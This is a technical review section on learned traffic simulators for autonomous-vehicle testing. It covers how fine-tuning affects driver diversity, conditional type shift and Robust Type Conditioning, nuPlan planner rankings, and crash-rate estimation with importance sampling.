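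In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) train their model, SMART-R1, with CAT-K, then with reinforcement learning on the realism score, then with CAT-K again. They added the last stage to bring the model back towards the recorded distribution after reinforcement learning had moved it towards the score. On a small validation set, reinforcement learning raised realism from 0.7734 to 0.7740 and increased the closest rollout's distance to the recording from 1.398 to 1.422 metres. The final stage raised realism to 0.7746 and left the distance almost unchanged. But on the competition's test set, the finished model's closest rollout was nearer to the recording than that of CAT-K alone.

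Pei and colleagues' evidence that SMART-R1 remains varied consists of two rollouts at one junction, one cautious and one aggressive. These show that the model can still produce both behaviours, but not how often it produces each, so they don't establish whether closed-loop training made it less varied.

### Spread before and after fine-tuning

*Flow-ERD* compares these methods most directly, measuring Cross-Pair Diversity (the spread between rollouts) on 4% of the Waymo validation scenes. Its table includes DecompGAIL, a recent form of GAIL that evaluates an agent's relation to the road separately from its relation to its neighbours. DecompGAIL trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, according to the supplement to *RoaD* (2026).

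| Model | Realism | Diversity | Change in diversity | Closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART before fine-tuning | 0.7807 | 0.166 | – | 1.323 m |
| with CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.149 | −10% | 1.300 m |
| with RoaD | 0.7847 | 0.159 | −4% | 1.260 m |
| with RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.151 | −9% | 1.299 m |
| with DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 0.142 | −14% | 1.287 m |

All four methods raised realism and reduced the measured spread, and the adversarial one reduced it most. It is less certain whether they lost any modes. The closest rollout moved nearer to the recording for every method, so the models probably still make the choices that many recorded drivers made. Some of the lost spread was probably just drift, which fine-tuning is supposed to remove. A rare mode could still have disappeared unnoticed, because losing it would hardly change either average.

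Symphony's curvature divergence would help separate these explanations, because its histogram changes if cars stop turning right but not if they wobble less and still take the same exits.

How much a method narrows behaviour also depends on the starting model, so a single percentage can't describe the effect in general. When *Flow-ERD* applied RoaD to its own flow model, diversity fell from 0.186 to 0.164, or 12%, compared with 4% for SMART.

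### Entropy in Flow-ERD

Flow-ERD fine-tunes its flow model by minimising the reverse KL divergence between the model's closed-loop behaviour q and the data p. The divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\mathbb E_q[\log p]-H(q).$$

The first part is small when the model does things that are common in the data. Minimising it alone would make the model always choose the most common behaviour. The entropy H(q) rewards the model for varying its behaviour, and when its weight is exactly 1, the combined objective is optimal when the model matches the true distribution.

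This balance can easily be lost in practice. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) start from the reverse divergence and add a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. They then drop the entropy, which they found unnecessary, replace −log p with the distance to the one recorded future, and use the policy's mean action instead of sampling. At the junction, such a policy would either average the two exits or settle on the more common one, depending on how the distance treats large errors. They compared the overall distribution of accelerations with that in the recordings, which does not measure whether a driver's choices vary within a scene.

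Even with the entropy included, reverse KL tends to favour dominant modes when training is imperfect, because a mode that the model rarely produces hardly affects the loss. Flow-ERD counters this by giving the entropy extra weight γ:

$$J=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\gamma H(q),\qquad q^*\propto p^{\,\beta},\quad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

The ideal result q* is a flattened version of the data, in which rare behaviours are more common than in the original. The table gives the ideal shares for different total entropy weights, 1 + γ.

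| Total weight on entropy | β | Behaviour shown by 30% of drivers | Behaviour shown by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 30.2% | 1.05% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39.6% | 9.1% |

A large weight would make rare behaviour far too common, but the main setting in *Flow-ERD*, β = 0.99, barely changes the ideal proportions.

A flow model gives no simple formula for the probability of a rollout, so the training program compares two other networks. One is a frozen copy of the original model, which stands in for the data. The other learns continually from the current model's own rollouts. For each generated sequence of actions, both networks estimate the direction in which similar sequences become more probable. The program then moves the sequence along

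$$\beta\,g_{\text{data}}-g_{\text{model}}.$$

The first term pulls actions towards behaviour that is common in the data, and the second pushes them away from what the model already does often. Setting β slightly below 1 weakens that pull. The updates cover only the first two seconds of a rollout. The method also has no information about modes that the original model had already lost, because the frozen copy stands in for the data.

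| Model | Realism | Diversity | Closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.186 | 1.302 m |
| Flow-ERD without extra entropy (β = 1) | 0.7876 | 0.168 | 1.262 m |
| Flow-ERD with extra entropy (β = 0.99) | 0.7869 | 0.183 | 1.272 m |

Fine-tuning reduced diversity by 9% without the extra entropy but only 2% with it, and most of the gain in realism remained with the extra entropy. Changing β from 1 to 0.99 increased diversity by about 9%, much more than one would expect from such a small change in the ideal distribution. The extra entropy probably works mainly by offsetting the narrowing that imperfect training causes.

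Little of the recovered diversity comes from bad driving. Lowering β from 1 to 0.98 raised diversity by 0.0202, and by 0.0189 on a stricter measure that discounts vehicles which collide or cross the road edge.

The paper also classifies the manoeuvres of one car in 64 rollouts of each of 1,048 scenes, and finds that they become more evenly spread as β falls. In one example scene, the car almost always goes straight on under SMART. Flow-ERD with β = 1 varies how the car carries out the same manoeuvres, and β = 0.99 also produces some U-turns. This is better evidence of recovered modes than distance alone, but a more even spread isn't necessarily more accurate. A simple check would be to compare the total number of U-turns with the number in the recordings.

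The team submitted the version with β = 1 as its official entry in the Waymo competition because the leaderboard ranks entries by realism and does not measure diversity.

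## Why can an inferred driver type make an agent react wrongly, and how can this be repaired?

A policy that receives a driver type can run a red light even though almost every driver in its training data stopped. Suppose a recorded car waits at a light for four seconds and drives on when the light turns green. In training, the encoder infers a type from the whole recording, so the type may encode the four-second wait as well as the driver's goal and style. In simulation, the type is drawn from the prior instead, and a type that encodes a four-second wait may be paired with a light that stays red for ten seconds. A policy that has learned to wait for as long as the type indicates will then enter the junction after four seconds, while the light is still red.

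In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl and colleagues call this mismatch conditional type shift. Unlike covariate shift, which takes a policy into unfamiliar states, it can occur in a familiar state if the combination of state and type is new. The combination is new because, in training, the type always matched what happened next.

### Two ways to encode the same drivers

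Igl and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision at a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green. In this example, 90% of drivers are attentive, so they stop at red and go at green. The other 10% are inattentive and do the opposite.

The encoder receives both the light and the driver's action, and it could use its two types to encode the action, "go" or "stop". The policy would then reproduce every recording perfectly by following the type and ignoring the light. In use, the type is drawn from the prior, which gives "go" half the time because half of the recorded drivers go. The draw is independent of the light, so the car would disobey the light 50% of the time.

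The encoder could instead use the two types to represent "attentive" and "inattentive" drivers. The policy then needs the light to determine the action, and it again reproduces every recording perfectly. The prior draws "inattentive" 10% of the time, so the car disobeys the light 10% of the time, as in the data. The table shows 1,000 approaches.

| | Stops at red | Goes at red | Goes at green | Stops at green |
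|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Type encodes the action | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Type encodes attention | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

In every row, 500 cars go and 500 stop, so a measure that counted only the total number of stopped cars across all approaches would give a perfect score to the simulator in which 250 cars run a red light.

The KL penalty between encoder and prior is lower on average when the type encodes attention (0.33 nats) than when it encodes the action (0.69 nats), because attention is more predictable. But engineers often give this penalty a small weight β to keep the type from collapsing. At β = 0.01, which worked well on two of the navigation tasks by Datres and colleagues, the total loss of the two solutions differs by only 0.004 nats, so training only weakly favours the one that works in use.

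Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, describe the choice of β as a lose-lose trade-off. A large β makes the policy less varied, while a small β lets in information about chance events, which the policy cannot reproduce.

### The theorem

Igl and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind must lose touch with its surroundings under certain conditions. Let S be the light, A the recorded action and Â the simulated one. Ĝₑ is a type from the encoder and Ĝₚ a type from the prior. H stands for entropy and I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The theorem assumes that the policy reproduces the training data perfectly. If

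$$H(A\mid \hat G_e)<I(S;A)\quad\text{and}\quad H(A\mid\hat G_e)=H(\hat A\mid\hat G_p),$$

then I(S; Â) < I(S; A), meaning that the light has less influence on the simulated driver than on the recorded ones.

The first condition holds when the type reveals more about the action than the driver's own choice can account for, so some of its information must come from the light. The other condition holds when the policy relies on the type as much in use as in training. The published proof uses a three-variable form of mutual information, but a shorter chain gives the same result:

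$$I(S;\hat A)\le I(S;\hat A\mid\hat G_p)\le H(\hat A\mid\hat G_p)=H(A\mid\hat G_e)<I(S;A).$$

The first step works because the simulator draws the type independently of the light.

In the example, the action has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the light leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because one driver in ten disobeys it, so the light carries 0.53 bits about the action. If the type encodes the action, knowing the type leaves no uncertainty. Both conditions then hold and, by the chain, the light has no influence in use. If the type encodes attention, knowing it leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the action. This exceeds 0.53 bits, so the theorem does not apply, and the light still carries 0.53 bits about the action.

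Inferred types can make agents react wrongly even when the theorem does not apply. Suppose the encoder has four types and encodes the action for 40% of drivers and attention for the other 60%. The types leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty, which is above the threshold, yet the simulated cars disobey the light 26% of the time.

### Causal confusion

A policy that follows the type instead of the light is an example of causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the indicator, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the indicator stays dark until somebody brakes. When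 the dashboard is removed from the input, the network has to use the pedestrian to predict braking, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the extra input made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions but worse at playing. They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions while the other averaged 3.4.

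The way to find a true cause is to intervene, for instance by switching the indicator on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected states or by measuring how well the policy performs with each subset. *GABRIL* (2025) instead gets information about causes from the demonstrator's gaze.

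Igl and colleagues point out that drawing a type from the prior is also an intervention, because it changes the type without changing the light. It is hard to know what the driver should do next, because the recording doesn't show how they would have acted with the same attitude and a different light.

### Robust Type Conditioning

Igl and colleagues' remedy, Robust Type Conditioning (RTC), uses a discriminator in place of the missing answer. Each batch of recordings has two parts:

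1. For a fraction f of the recordings, the encoder supplies the type. The policy drives a rollout, and training compares the rollout with the recording. A discriminator also scores how easily it can recognise the rollout as simulated.
2. For the remaining recordings, the prior supplies the type. No recording shows the right response to that type in that scene, so training uses the discriminator's score alone.

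The full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RTC}}=\mathbb E_{\hat g\sim e(\hat g\mid\tau)}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{kl}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big]+\mathbb E_{\hat g\sim p(\hat g)}\big[\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_t\log D(s_t,a_t).$$

Here e is the encoder and p the prior. L_rec measures the distance from the recording and L_kl the mismatch between encoder and prior. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is simulated, as in GAIL, and the weights β and λ set the balance. (The paper prints L_adv with the opposite sign, which would make it a reward.)

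The policy has no input showing where a type came from, so it must treat types from both sources alike. At the traffic light, a policy that followed "go" and "stop" would go at red in half of the rollouts with prior types, compared with a tenth of the recordings. An ideal discriminator comparing these rollouts with the recordings would give D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for going at red and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 for stopping. Training would therefore push the policy towards responding to the light. The reconstruction loss still requires the policy to reproduce the behaviour of drivers who ran the light, which it can do if the type encodes attention.

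Training holds the prior fixed in the last term because the policy could otherwise score better by drawing only types that are easy to drive convincingly, which would change the proportions of driver types. The discriminator can still cause the problems of adversarial training, such as mode dropping, but the reconstruction loss works against them by requiring the policy to reproduce each recording.

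The method also depends on how well the policy generalises. Igl and colleagues rely on the policy to produce roughly the right behaviour for a new pairing of driver type and scene, which the discriminator can then refine.

### Experiments with and without prior types

The Double Goal Problem, the smaller of Igl and colleagues' two experiments, combines a free choice with outside events. An expert starts at the centre of a plane and approaches one of two slowly moving goals, choosing the lower one 75% of the time. The goals' starting positions and directions are random. Performance is the number of steps the agent spends within 0.1 of a goal, and distributional realism is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's choices of goal.

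Every policy could output two bell curves, so none was limited to a single mode. Over 20 training runs, model-based GAIL followed the goals better than plain cloning but did not match the expert's preference well. A hierarchical policy trained only on encoder types matched the preference very well but was worse at reaching the goals. RTC did well on both measures. InfoGAIL's reward for recognisable types reduced performance without improving the match.

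The other experiment used 487,000 nine-second segments of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The policies controlled some of the road users, and the rest followed their recorded paths. In the table, the naive hierarchy is the policy trained only on encoder types. "Routes" uses Symphony's hand-made type without Symphony's search. The divergences are in thousandths, with standard deviations over 20 training runs.

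| Method | Segments with collisions | Closest of 16 rollouts | Curvature divergence | Progress divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1.2% | – | – | – |
| Model-based GAIL, no types | 5.4% | 1.34 m | 1.32 ± 1.48 | 3.81 ± 1.29 |
| With routes | 6.4% | 1.40 m | 0.97 ± 0.62 | 6.44 ± 5.25 |
| InfoGAIL, discrete types | 4.8% | 1.35 m | 0.77 ± 0.44 | 4.01 ± 1.45 |
| Naive hierarchy | 35.1% | 1.12 m | 1.76 ± 2.05 | 2.54 ± 0.63 |
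| RTC, continuous types | 4.2% | 1.15 m | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 2.17 ± 0.65 |
| RTC, discrete types | 4.2% | 1.12 m | 0.89 ± 0.66 | 2.56 ± 0.54 |

The naive hierarchy was also trained with a discriminator, but never on types sampled from the prior. Adding these types to its training cut collisions from 35.1% to 4.2%, which is strong evidence that they matter. Igl and colleagues attribute the collisions to types that encode when to brake or start driving.

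Some of the collisions may have had a simpler cause, such as a prior that produced types the encoder seldom used. Training on prior types would also help with that. One could separate the two explanations by giving the naive policy types that the encoder inferred from other recordings. These types would be ordinary but unrelated to the scene.

Only the naive hierarchy's collision rate shows how badly it drove. The closest of its 16 rollouts was as near to the recording as RTC's closest, and the hierarchy matched the distribution of distances covered better than GAIL did.

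There is strong evidence that RTC improves distributional realism for distance covered, as both versions beat GAIL by a wide margin over the 20 runs. For curvature, the continuous version was clearly better and very consistent, but the discrete version did slightly worse than InfoGAIL. RTC's collision rate was still more than three times that of the recordings, so conditional type shift is not the only problem in closed loop.

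### Types that contain fewer outside events

One alternative is to choose a type that contains little information about outside events. In Symphony, Igl and colleagues use routes, which don't include how long a car waits. Routes therefore largely avoid the shift, but they also omit driving style. In the Waymo experiment, adding routes improved curvature divergence on average but not progress divergence.

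A goal position can carry more information about such events. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023) give an example in *TrafficBots* of a car that stops at a red light and is still there when the recording ends. Its last position is at the stop line, so a policy given this position as its goal can learn that the car stopped because it had arrived. They replace the goal with a destination, estimated by extending the recorded path along the road. They represent the driver's remaining traits with a "personality", a learned type that stays fixed for the whole rollout.

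The tests compare destinations with goals. In the last row, the car keeps its goal after reaching it, but in the middle row it drops the goal.

| Input to the policy | Collisions | Red lights run | Stops without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 11.5% | 1.31% | 19.1% |
| Last recorded position, dropped once reached | 12.3% | 1.35% | 20.2% |
| Last recorded position, kept | 15.1% | 1.40% | 23.3% |

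The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be chance, but the last row is clearly worse on collisions and needless stops. In these tests the simulator gave every car its own recorded destination or goal, so the problem could be worse in use, when these are drawn at random. When the policy had to predict the goals itself, the version that dropped each goal once the car reached it ended 3.44 metres from the recording in the best of six rollouts, compared with 3.66 metres for the version with destinations.

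Zhang and colleagues' tests of the personality also show that information about the future can leak into it. With a weaker KL penalty, rollouts using personalities inferred from the full recording followed that recording more closely, with the distance falling from 0.80 to 0.47 metres. But the cars ran more red lights, and predictions using personalities from the prior got worse. Drawing a new personality at every step, as TrafficSim does, had the same effects, because a type that can change at every step can store much more information about what happens next. *TrafficBots V1.5* (2024) keeps the destination and the fixed personality.

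Another weakness of TrafficBots is that it infers each driver's personality from the complete recording, even during simulation. If the tested vehicle does something different from the recorded car, the personality may still contain reactions to events that no longer happen. Engineers can choose personalities directly, but Rahmani and colleagues warn that extreme values can produce driving that matches no observed human pattern, and that it is often unclear which trait a value represents.

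### Filters and collision penalties

In BITS, Xu and colleagues use a filter that rejects paths with predicted collisions or road departures. Igl and colleagues regard this filter as a way to reduce the damage from conditional type shift without removing its cause. It can reject a path when a car's goal would take it into cross traffic. But it would not reject the path of a car whose goal keeps it waiting at a green light, or of one that runs a red light when nobody is crossing, because neither car hits anything or leaves the road.

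TrafficSim has a related problem with several drivers at once. In training, the types of two drivers at a narrow gap are compatible because the encoder infers both from the same recording. In use, the simulator draws the types separately, so the drivers may both try to go first. Igl and colleagues suggest that Suo and colleagues' collision penalty may help partly by reducing conditional type shift. This is plausible because the penalty, like RTC's adversarial loss, applies to rollouts with types drawn from the prior. However, it covers only collisions, and unlike a good discriminator, it also discourages the collisions that real drivers have.

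Yang and colleagues remove information about outside events from the type itself. They study reinforcement learning policies that are given a target reward. In their example, one action earns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 10. A policy given a target of 100 imitates the cases in which the first action earned 100, so it chooses that action, which earns 1 on average.

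They require that the type z reveal nothing about the next state once the past and the current action are known:

$$I(s_{t+1};\,z\mid \tau_{0:t-1},s_t,a_t)=0,$$

where τ₀:ₜ₋₁ is the trajectory up to the current step. They impose the same condition on rewards. The type may still contain the driver's later actions, as long as it does not also reveal the events that prompted them. At the traffic light, a similar rule would require the type and the light to be independent. It would exclude "go" and "stop", which share 0.53 bits with the light, and allow "attentive" and "inattentive", which share none.

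In practice, another network estimates how much the type reveals, and training penalises the encoder accordingly. This did better than a KL penalty in highly random environments. However, Yang and colleagues aimed for a high reward and did not test whether the policy reproduced the proportions of different behaviours.

### Follow-up work

The same leak appears in models that learn robot actions from video. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, study models that infer a "latent action" from two consecutive frames and use it to predict the later frame from the earlier one. The background may also change between the frames, and the model can get information about that change only through the latent action. They prove that, for a linear model, the best solution always puts some of this information into the latent action.

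They tested a larger model on pairs of videos in which different-looking robots make the same movement. They inferred the latent action from robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, then applied it to that same frame of robot A. The prediction looked like robot B, so the latent action had carried robot B's appearance as well as its movement.

Training creates less pressure for leakage in a driving policy, because the policy has to reproduce only the driver's actions, not the whole scene. In the traffic-light example, a type that encodes the driver's attention reproduces the data perfectly without any information about the light. Lee and colleagues' remedies include using a small number of labelled actions and exchanging latent actions between videos with the same movement but different surroundings. The exchange resembles RTC's use of prior types, but the correct answer comes from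 the paired videos, and recorded traffic has no such pairs.

Recent traffic models still use types that depend on the future. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents NIVA, which infers a driving style from past and future motion in training but draws it from a fixed normal distribution in simulation. NIVA scored 0.754 for realism in the Waymo competition, close to the 0.760 of the best model in the paper's comparison. Its KL penalty has full weight, which should limit how much information about the future leaks into the style. But the paper does not compare styles inferred by the encoder with styles drawn from the prior. Its evidence about style is a figure of one agent that drives further and more aggressively with one style than with another, which doesn't show whether the agent still reacts correctly when events contradict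 its style.

### Policies without inferred types

A policy avoids conditional type shift if all its inputs are also available when it runs. MotionLM, for example, has no types and chooses each movement from the scene and the movements so far. At the traffic light, such a policy can learn to go on red 10% of the time. *Flow-ERD* also works without lasting types.

Without a driver type, a policy can keep the same driving style over time only by using the driver's own history. This works well at the two side streets. If a policy with memory hurried past the first, it can infer that it is simulating a driver in a hurry.

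The same inference goes wrong if the cause lies outside the driver. Suppose drivers at a junction can see over a hedge, but the recording car's sensors cannot. The road behind the hedge is clear half the time, and drivers pull out only when it is clear. A policy that cannot see over the hedge learns to start pulling out half the time. Its own movement then looks like evidence that the road is clear, because the road was always clear when drivers in the data pulled out. In a simulator that places a car behind the hedge half the time, regardless of what the policy does, the policy would pull out in front of that car in 25% of approaches, unless it saw the car in time to stop.

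Seff and colleagues acknowledge that MotionLM can make such errors, known as self-delusion. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) works through a small example in which the delusions are worst when the expert acts predictably and the environment is very random. In that case, the policy gets most of its evidence about the hidden cause from its own past actions.

A policy with a memory may also learn to repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that do this because the previous action predicts the next one so well. A car that was stationary a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still stationary, so a policy that copies its last action has a very low error on recorded data but may never move off at a green light. Removing the history would prevent this, but it would also remove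 the information that keeps a driver's style consistent.

Models without types also make it harder to request a particular kind of driver. *PersonaDrive* (2026) criticises several capable driving models for producing a single learned behaviour instead of a controllable range of styles. It also distinguishes style labels inferred after an ordinary drive from styles that drivers were instructed to adopt. An instruction given before the drive cannot contain information about what happens later, so it avoids the leak. But people told to drive aggressively may not drive as aggressive people do, and the instructions do not show how common each style is.

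### Choices that depend on events

Drivers also change their plans in response to traffic. Suppose there is a queue on the road ahead in a third of approaches to a junction. When there is a queue, 60% of drivers turn right to avoid it, and when there is none, 15% turn right. Overall, 30% turn right. A simulator that draws "right" or "straight on" in advance, in the correct overall proportions, produces these results in 900 approaches:

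| | Right turns with a queue (300 approaches) | Right turns without a queue (600 approaches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Route drawn in advance | 90 | 180 | 270 |

A type could solve this by encoding how the driver responds to a queue. If 15% of drivers always turned right, 45% did so only when there was a queue, and 40% never did, independent draws would give the correct numbers in both columns. But a recording of someone turning right beside a queue does not show whether that person would have turned anyway, so the encoder cannot identify the type from one drive. RTC's discriminator could detect that too few cars turn when there is a queue, which the pooled curvature histogram cannot reveal.

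Igl and colleagues call the missing property conditional distributional realism, meaning that simulated behaviour should match the recorded distribution given a particular turn of events, as well as over all events together. They leave this to future work and expect it to require new models and metrics.

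## What does the variety of simulated drivers change in the testing of autonomous vehicles?

The drivers in a simulator affect both the score a tested vehicle gets and the crash rate engineers estimate for it. Developers can supply these drivers in several ways, each of which leaves out something the vehicle will meet on the road.

### Ways to fill the road

The simplest way to simulate varied drivers is to replay recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark that offers replay as one of two kinds of traffic. Replay keeps the real differences between drivers across scenes, but the replayed drivers don't react to the tested vehicle. A driver who closed the gap at a merge in the recording will close it even if the tested vehicle is already there.

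nuPlan's other kind of traffic does react. Its cars start where the recorded cars were, then follow the centre of the lane and use the Intelligent Driver Model to keep their distance from the car in front. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that such a car takes no account of vehicles in neighbouring lanes. It ignores a vehicle that is trying to change lanes, then brakes too hard when that vehicle cuts in. Software that pushes into every gap can do well in this traffic, because the car behind gives way in the end. Pedestrians and cyclists keep to their recordings even in this mode, because nuPlan's developers considered their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model.

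Learned agents can make room early or refuse to, depending on the recordings they were trained on. They can also lack a behaviour without any visible sign, either because training dropped it or because the simulator always picks the most likely movement. With a rule-based driver, an engineer can at least read the rule and see what is missing.

In self-play, agents learn by driving among copies of themselves and are rewarded for reaching a goal without crashing. They practise in many situations that are missing from the recordings and can become very good at avoiding collisions, which makes them poor at representing distracted drivers, such as someone looking at a phone. The reward also doesn't train them to match how often human drivers refuse to yield, for example in 10% of merges rather than 0% or 50%. Some developers add a reward for movements that are likely under a model of human driving,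 but this helps only with behaviour that the model still reproduces.

In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), Zhang and colleagues at the autonomous-driving company Waabi described the industry's existing methods as replay and rigid hand-written rules. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues made the same criticism of well-known simulators, including Tesla's and NVIDIA's. They thought these simulators focused more on realistic vehicles and sensors than on realistic drivers. Hagedorn's team, which includes researchers at Bosch, has since released learned agents that can replace nuPlan's rule-based cars.

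### Does different traffic change the ranking?

Two studies from 2025 ran the same driving software in rule-based and learned traffic. Both used nuPlan to score planners, the parts of the software that choose the vehicle's path. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and a safe time gap to other vehicles. A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision or drives off the road.

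*nuPlan-R* replaced the rule-based cars with a diffusion model trained on recordings. On a random selection of scenes, the four best planners stayed in the same order. On a set of difficult scenes, the order changed:

| Planner | How it works | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | rules with a learned correction | 76.1 (1st) | 67.4 (3rd) |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.2 (2nd) | 67.3 (4th) |
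| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.8 (3rd) | 75.7 (1st) |
| IDM | rules | 62.3 (4th) | 57.5 (5th) |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.3 (5th) | 73.4 (2nd) |

PDM-Closed uses the Intelligent Driver Model to propose paths, so it may have had an advantage in traffic that follows the same model. The recorded human driver's path scored 68.8 in rule-based traffic, below PDM-Closed, but 85.9 in learned traffic, above every planner.

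The new ranking reflects more than safety. *nuPlan-R* also counts the share of difficult scenes in which a planner avoids a major failure, such as a severe collision or almost no progress. PDM-Closed did so slightly more often than PlanTF in learned traffic (80.9% against 79.4%), a difference of about four scenes. But PlanTF more often did reasonably well on safety, comfort and efficiency together, in 67.3% of scenes compared with 46.7% for PDM-Closed.

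Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners in traffic controlled by SMART, the widely used token model. Nearly all scores were lower than in rule-based traffic, although many planners improved in scenes with a lot of interaction, such as lane changes and turns. Scores fell in simple scenes for planners that imitate recordings and in harder scenes for rule-based planners. In the most extreme scenes, learned planners failed abruptly, while rule-based planners still handled basic driving reasonably well.

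In all the studies, rule-based planners do worse in difficult interactions when learned models control the traffic. Results for learned planners differ between studies, though most of these planners did better in *nuPlan-R*. One possible reason is that *nuPlan-R* controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested one and replays the recorded movements of the rest. Replay suits planners that stay close to the recorded path, as planners trained on recordings tend to do.

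Neither study isolates the effect of variety. To make their simulation repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose its most likely movement, so a driver with a 10% chance of refusing to yield would never refuse. The scores changed because the new drivers behaved and reacted differently, not because the same scene could turn out in several ways. *nuPlan-R* changed the drivers' reactions, realism and variety at the same time. Running the same planners in SMART traffic with sampled movements would show how much variety adds.

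Changing from replay to rule-based traffic also changes some planners' scores much more than others'. *MDG* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner's score falls from 89.9 to 82.8, while PDM-Closed's falls only from 92.8 to 92.1. *CaRL* (2025) attributes such losses to training imitation planners in traffic that does not react. Its own planner, which learns from rewards in simulation, scored 91.3 with replay and 90.6 with rule-based traffic.

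### Collisions caused by the simulated drivers

A poor traffic model can make good driving software look dangerous. *nuPlan-R* tested one planner in the difficult scenes with five kinds of traffic. The variety column gives the entropy of the simulated trajectories, and higher entropy means a wider range of movements.

| Traffic | Variety | Simulated cars leaving the road | Collisions with the tested vehicle |
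|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.988 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Rule-based | 0.841 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Diffusion model without step-by-step reactions | 0.979 | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Nexus, a reactive diffusion model | 0.975 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| The reactive model of *nuPlan-R* | 0.987 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The same planner had six times as many collisions in the worst traffic as in the best, although the two diffusion models that generated the traffic had almost the same measured variety. Simulated drivers can therefore make a wide range of movements and still fail to react.

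Such collisions also hide real differences between vehicles. Suppose two versions of the software would crash in 1 and 2 of every 10,000 merges on the road. In a simulator without errors, each version needs about 80,000 runs before the expected difference exceeds the margin of error at 90% confidence. If faulty simulated drivers also hit each version in 1% of runs, the expected counts rise to about 101 and 102 in 10,000. The second version appears to crash 1% more often instead of twice as often, and each version needs about 5.4 million runs. The ranking could reverse if the faulty drivers were slow to brake, because they would run into the more cautious version more often.

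nuPlan reduces this problem by penalising only the collisions for which the planner is at fault. But assigning fault doesn't remove every error. A simulated car that stops for no reason on an empty road, as in the example that Wang and colleagues give, may lead to a rear-end collision for which the rules blame the tested vehicle. Ignoring the other driver's faults also removes crashes that a careful vehicle could have avoided, including many with drivers who refuse to yield.

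### From crashes to a crash rate

A score can rank vehicles, but determining whether a vehicle is safer than a human driver requires its crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) defines this rate as the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, and notes that the estimate is meaningful only if the simulated traffic is representative of real traffic.

Crashes are rare, so the estimate takes a lot of driving. For a margin of error of 30% at 90% confidence, a test needs about

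$$\left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 30$$

crashes, however rare they are. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, give a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for average drivers in the United States. A vehicle with the same rate would need about 16 million miles to have 30 crashes, and the developer would have to start again after each major change to the software.

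Importance sampling reduces this effort. The engineer makes dangerous behaviour more common in the test, then gives each resulting crash less weight. If P(x) is the probability of a complete run x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated crash probability is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

The factor 𝟏 is 1 for a run with a crash and 0 otherwise. A run with a crash that is five times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic counts as one fifth of a crash.

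In the merge where 10% of drivers refuse to yield, suppose the tested vehicle crashes in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with such a driver and never with other drivers. Its true crash rate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 merges. The table gives the expected results of a million runs. The weights in the middle columns are calculated from the correct frequency of refusals, and those in the last two from a driver model in which only 0.73% refuse, as in the bell curve fitted to this merge.

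| Refusals in the test | Crashes | Weight (10% refuse) | Estimate per million | Weight (0.73% refuse) | Estimate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.073 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0146 | 7.3 |
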